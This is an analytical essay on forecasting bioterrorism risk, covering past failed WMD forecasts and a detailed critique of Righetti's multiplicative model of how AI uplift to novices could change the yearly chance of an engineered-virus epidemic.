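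In December 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress also warned that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) later repeated the forecast and called it unanimous, although the Arms Control Association reported that one of the commissioners, Henry Sokolski, had criticised it. According to the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism*, the commission never explained how it had reached its forecast, beyond saying that it had talked to many experts. The forecast was not entirely independent of Lugar's survey, because Graham Allison, another commissioner, had also answered that survey.

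No mass-casualty attack followed, but the forecast is hard to mark as wrong because of its wording. It set no minimum number of deaths, so a generous reader could count the ricin letters sent to President Obama in 2013. The commission could also have said that the world had acted in time, though the title of its progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking*, suggests it did not think so.

### A bet on a million casualties

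In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The stake was $400, according to UnHerd. Rees could also have won because of an accident, so the bet did not test terrorists' abilities alone.

Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, but the two men still could not tell who had won. They agreed that Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory. Rees (2021) asked in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* whether it was time to decide the bet. Pinker explains in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that they eventually let a question about Covid's origin on the forecasting site Metaculus settle it. Pinker won on those terms, but he accepts that this does not resolve the scientific question.

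In this case, millions of people had died and it was still unclear whether the forecast had come true. A forecast of a biological attack could also come true without anyone knowing, since investigators in Oregon took a year to recognise an attack on one small town.

### What a quiet period can prove

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for events that have not happened yet:

*highest plausible yearly chance ≈ 3 ÷ number of years without the event*

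After 20 years without an attack, the upper limit on the annual chance of one is about 15 percent. If the true chance were that high, a 20-year period would pass without an attack only about 4 percent of the time. That figure rises to 36 percent if the annual chance is 5 percent, 82 percent if it is 1 percent, and 98 percent if it is 0.1 percent. The record is therefore evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but it provides little basis for choosing between 1 percent and 0.1 percent. For an epidemic that kills a million people, expected deaths are 10,000 a year at 1 percent and 1,000 a year at 0.1 percent.

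The rule also assumes that the danger stays constant. Twenty years without useful AI advisers provide little evidence about the next 20 years with them, except perhaps about how many people want to start an epidemic.

In 2018, Leitenberg reviewed the roughly 25 years since Aum's attempts and judged the current threat from all four types of weapon to be very low. He thinks that analysts after 2001 worked in a climate of apprehension that "essentially fed on itself". His most useful criticism is of the method behind the US government's biological threat assessments. They ran millions of simulations of how an agent would disperse, varying factors such as wind and temperature, but assumed that the attacker already had a high-quality product and did not discuss who could make or deliver it.

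### What forecasters expected of AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on AI and biological risk by Bridget Williams and colleagues, who questioned 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models, the estimate fell back to about 0.4 percent.

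Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had done so in April 2025, at least five years earlier than most had expected, so a condition the participants had treated as hypothetical was already true.

The risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5 percent already. The novices in the Active Site trial had access to o3 that summer, and they completed the core tasks no more often than people without AI. The forecasters were clearly wrong about how soon a model would pass the test, which would raise the estimate, but they may also have overestimated how much passing it would matter, which would lower it.

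### Righetti's six factors

Righetti used the same survey in his GovAI report, along with interviews, case studies and comparisons with other activities. He estimates the yearly chance that a lone actor, meaning at most five people, starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. An outbreak counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies five factors to get this chance:

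*people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance of an epidemic*

Multiplying the result by a sixth factor, the deaths in a typical epidemic, gives the expected deaths per year.

Righetti first divides potential attackers into laboratory biologists with doctorates, science graduates, and everyone else, leaving out people who could not afford the equipment. He scales American degree statistics up to the world. This is one of the better-supported factors.

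The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed much more about laboratory success. Some thought even a trained biologist would struggle with a virus outside his specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. Righetti settled on a 20 percent chance of success for biologists and 1 percent for graduates.

These rates account for people who give up. Righetti assumes that among people who put in a month of work, 32 percent continue for three months, 16 percent for six months and 8 percent for a year. The median respondent in the institute's survey gave a graduate a 0.8 percent chance of success after three months and 7 percent after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few people who continue for a year. Righetti concludes that, to make a large difference, an AI model would have to make success achievable for people who would otherwise stop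 after three to six months.

Operational success covers everything a laboratory trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. Someone who has managed the laboratory work is probably more careful than average, and Righetti allows for this. Suppose that out of 100 people, ten could do the laboratory work and 20 could do the rest. Two people could do both if the abilities are unrelated, but as many as ten could if the same kind of person is good at both.

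To estimate the share of people who would try, Righetti compared several kinds of rare violence. Past plotters who might have preferred an epidemic virus suggest a rate of about 0.01 per million science graduates a year. Publicly listed attempts by Americans to assassinate their president suggest about 0.1 per million people a year. He chose 0.03 per million for graduates and ten times that rate for biologists, who are more likely to think of using a virus. Some answers in the institute's survey implied up to 100 per million for biologists, which he considered unreasonably high. The historical record supports him, since about 20,000 biologists could complete the work in his model, and a rate of 100 per million would produce two competent attackers every year.

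Righetti puts the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic at 20 percent, relying heavily on private conversations with experts. The survey's participants split into two groups over whether any known virus could cause one. Using natural epidemics as a guide, he assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths. That average depends heavily on how much weight he gives to very rare epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

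### Multiplying them out

Righetti then imagines that AI crosses two thresholds. In a three-month trial, it lets ten more graduates in every hundred make a virus. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory. The arrows in the table show what he changes. The last two rows are the products of his rounded inputs, including the 20 percent chance of an epidemic.

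| | Biologists | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% |

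For biologists, the baseline takes 20 percent of 150,000 people, which is 30,000, and then 67 percent of those, which is about 20,000. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the expected number of competent attackers is 0.006 a year, or about one every 170 years. In the baseline, one release in five causes an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.12 percent a year.

Adding the three groups gives about 0.17 percent a year in the baseline and 1.4 percent with AI. Righetti's own results are 0.15 and 1.05 percent, because he ran simulations that draw each factor from a range instead of using one rounded number. His report is also inconsistent about novices' operational success, which is 33 percent in the summary and 26 percent in later tables. With 26 percent, the products are 0.16 and 1.1 percent, much closer to the simulations. (Some of the tables label this factor as the share of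 people caught or stopped, but the figures are success rates.)

Righetti assumes that AI would leave operational success unchanged because two effects roughly cancel out. AI would help people plan, but those who got through the laboratory stage with its help would be less exceptional than the few who can do so without it.

### From biologists to novices

Biologists account for about 70 percent of the baseline risk, although they make up less than 0.1 percent of the people in the model. With AI, their share falls to about 18 percent, even though their laboratory success doubles. Science graduates then account for 63 percent.

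AI therefore changes which assumptions matter most. If biologists were twice as willing to attack as Righetti thinks, the baseline risk would rise by 70 percent, but the risk with AI would rise by only 18 percent. Nobody can watch 220 million people the way employers and colleagues can watch a small profession, and there is even less evidence about how many of those people would attempt an attack.

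All of this assumes that AI is a very good laboratory coach, giving novices an elevenfold gain or close to it. No trial has found a gain near that size. The Active Site trial's pooled estimate for a typical task was a gain of about 1.4 times, and that estimate was uncertain. If AI multiplied laboratory success by 1.4 in all three groups and changed nothing else, the yearly risk would rise only from 0.17 to 0.24 percent.

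### How many would try

In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the share of novices who would try, reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something when they know their chances have improved. He offers no measurement of this effect, and none may exist. Without the doubling, the product is 0.8 percent instead of 1.4 percent. If ten times as many novices tried as in the baseline, it would be 5.9 percent.

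The effects of willingness and skill on risk also multiply. Righetti found that raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to about 10 percent gave fewer than 10,000 expected deaths a year. Raising only their willingness, to one per million, gave fewer than 33,000, while raising both gave more than 100,000. A company that measures only the gain in skill could therefore miss most of the increase in risk.

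If the model's rates apply to everyone in each group, and not just to people with the skill, they imply that about 2.6 people a year worldwide already make a serious attempt to create an epidemic virus. Novices would make 98 percent of these attempts, and only about one attempt in 300 would produce a release. Over 30 years there would be about 80 attempts, but Righetti counts only 13 people in START's database who pursued biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024.

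The gap may exist because most attempts fail in private and never reach a database. Leitenberg is sceptical of hidden plots. Two US officials told him around 2008 that several terrorist groups were interested in biological weapons, but ten years later he had seen no sign of any such group. Another possibility is that far fewer novices try than the model assumes. Correcting that would lower the baseline by less than a third, because biologists account for the rest, but it could remove most of the risk in the AI scenario. Or unskilled people may rarely try because they know they would fail, while the skilled few try at the rate Righetti gives.

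### Do the willing have the skill?

The last explanation depends on how intent and competence are related. In Righetti's model, they are linked across groups, since biologists are both more skilled and more willing. Within each group, though, the model treats them as unrelated, so a graduate who wants to start an epidemic is exactly as likely to be competent as any other graduate.

People with the skill to carry out an attack may be either less or more willing to try than others. Amodei suspects that people with the discipline for such work seldom want mass death. If he is right, the few graduates who could succeed today are less likely to try than their classmates. Righetti argues that skill could itself make people more willing, because someone who expects to need a year for a 1 percent chance of success will probably not bother, while someone who expects a 20 percent chance after three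 months might. Righetti suggests that future models formally include a link between skill and willingness.

The table shows how much difference it makes. "Skilled" here means able to complete both the laboratory work and the rest of the attack.

| Willingness of skilled people, compared with their group's average | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A third as willing | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Equally willing (Righetti's assumption) | 0.17% | 1.4% |
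| Three times as willing | 0.5% | 4.1% |

AI could also weaken the link between skill and willingness. Suppose skilled people are now a third as willing as average, because the work demands a discipline that violent people tend to lack. If AI made the work so easy that discipline no longer mattered, the risk would increase about 24-fold, from 0.06 percent (the top of the baseline column) to 1.4 percent (the middle of the AI column). But if skilled people are now three times as willing as average, and AI mainly gives skill to people with no special interest in viruses, the same gain in skill would raise the risk less than threefold, from 0.5 to 1.4 percent.

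The historical cases do not show which view is closer to the truth. Al-Qaeda and Aum wanted mass death and put poorly qualified people in charge of their biology work, which fits Amodei's view. The anthrax letters apparently came from one of the most skilled people in the field, though he does not seem to have wanted mass death. If someone using AI still needed months of patient laboratory work, much of today's filter would remain.

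### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to review the model and give their own estimates. The experts included Gary Ackerman, who founded START's division on unconventional weapons, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether the danger of bioweapons is exaggerated. The table gives central estimates, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. For the reviewers, the central estimates and ranges are medians of their individual answers.

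| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15 to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01 to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The central estimates are close, but this is weaker support than it appears. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's numbers and reasoning before they gave their own, which may have drawn them towards his. He acknowledges this as a trade-off for giving them more information. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For several factors, one reviewer's entire range lay outside another's.

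The experts by themselves expected AI to have a smaller effect than Righetti did. They thought it would raise the number of people able to make a virus from 75,000 to 350,000, while he expected a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. Their estimate of the yearly risk tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, and his rose sevenfold.

The ranges are so wide that they overlap heavily. The top of Righetti's baseline range, 1.4 percent, is higher than his central estimate with AI. Someone could accept his model, choose pessimistic inputs within his ranges, and conclude that the danger today is already greater than what he expects from a much better AI.

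### False precision

A figure as precise as 1.05 percent can imply more knowledge than anyone has. Righetti himself cites critics who doubt that such calculations suit terrorism at all. He notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism. The result can also depend heavily on how many stages an analyst divides a plot into. If each stage has a 50 percent chance of success, a plot with five stages has a 1 in 32 chance overall and one with 20 stages has about a one in a million chance, though 50 percent may seem like a moderate estimate for each stage in both cases.

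Such errors will take a long time to show up in the record. If the true risk were 0.15 percent a year, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the record to favour that figure over 1.05 percent by ten to one. Lugar's respondents, by contrast, made forecasts high enough for 20 years of evidence to count against them.

Righetti replies that people have to make decisions about AI models anyway, and that a simple risk model lets others see and dispute the assumptions behind those decisions. Critics of the 2008 commission could say that "more likely than not" sounded too high, but they could not say which step they disagreed with, because the commission had not published any. By contrast, a reader who thinks Righetti overestimates novices' willingness can change that one number and see the risk with AI fall from 1.4 to 0.8 percent.

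This is a good defence of the model but a weaker defence of its headline results. Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, and concludes that they would justify targeted safeguards but not an overreaction. But his range for the toll with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and many people would choose different policies at the two ends.

The ratio between the two scenarios is probably more reliable than the estimate for either one. The chance that a released virus causes an epidemic is among the hardest factors to estimate, but it doesn't affect the ratio because it is the same in both scenarios, as is the number of deaths an epidemic would cause. The ratio depends only on how much AI improves people's skill and how many of them would use it. Trials can measure the first, and Righetti thinks governments may be able to estimate the second better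 than outside researchers because they have information about plots that never became public.
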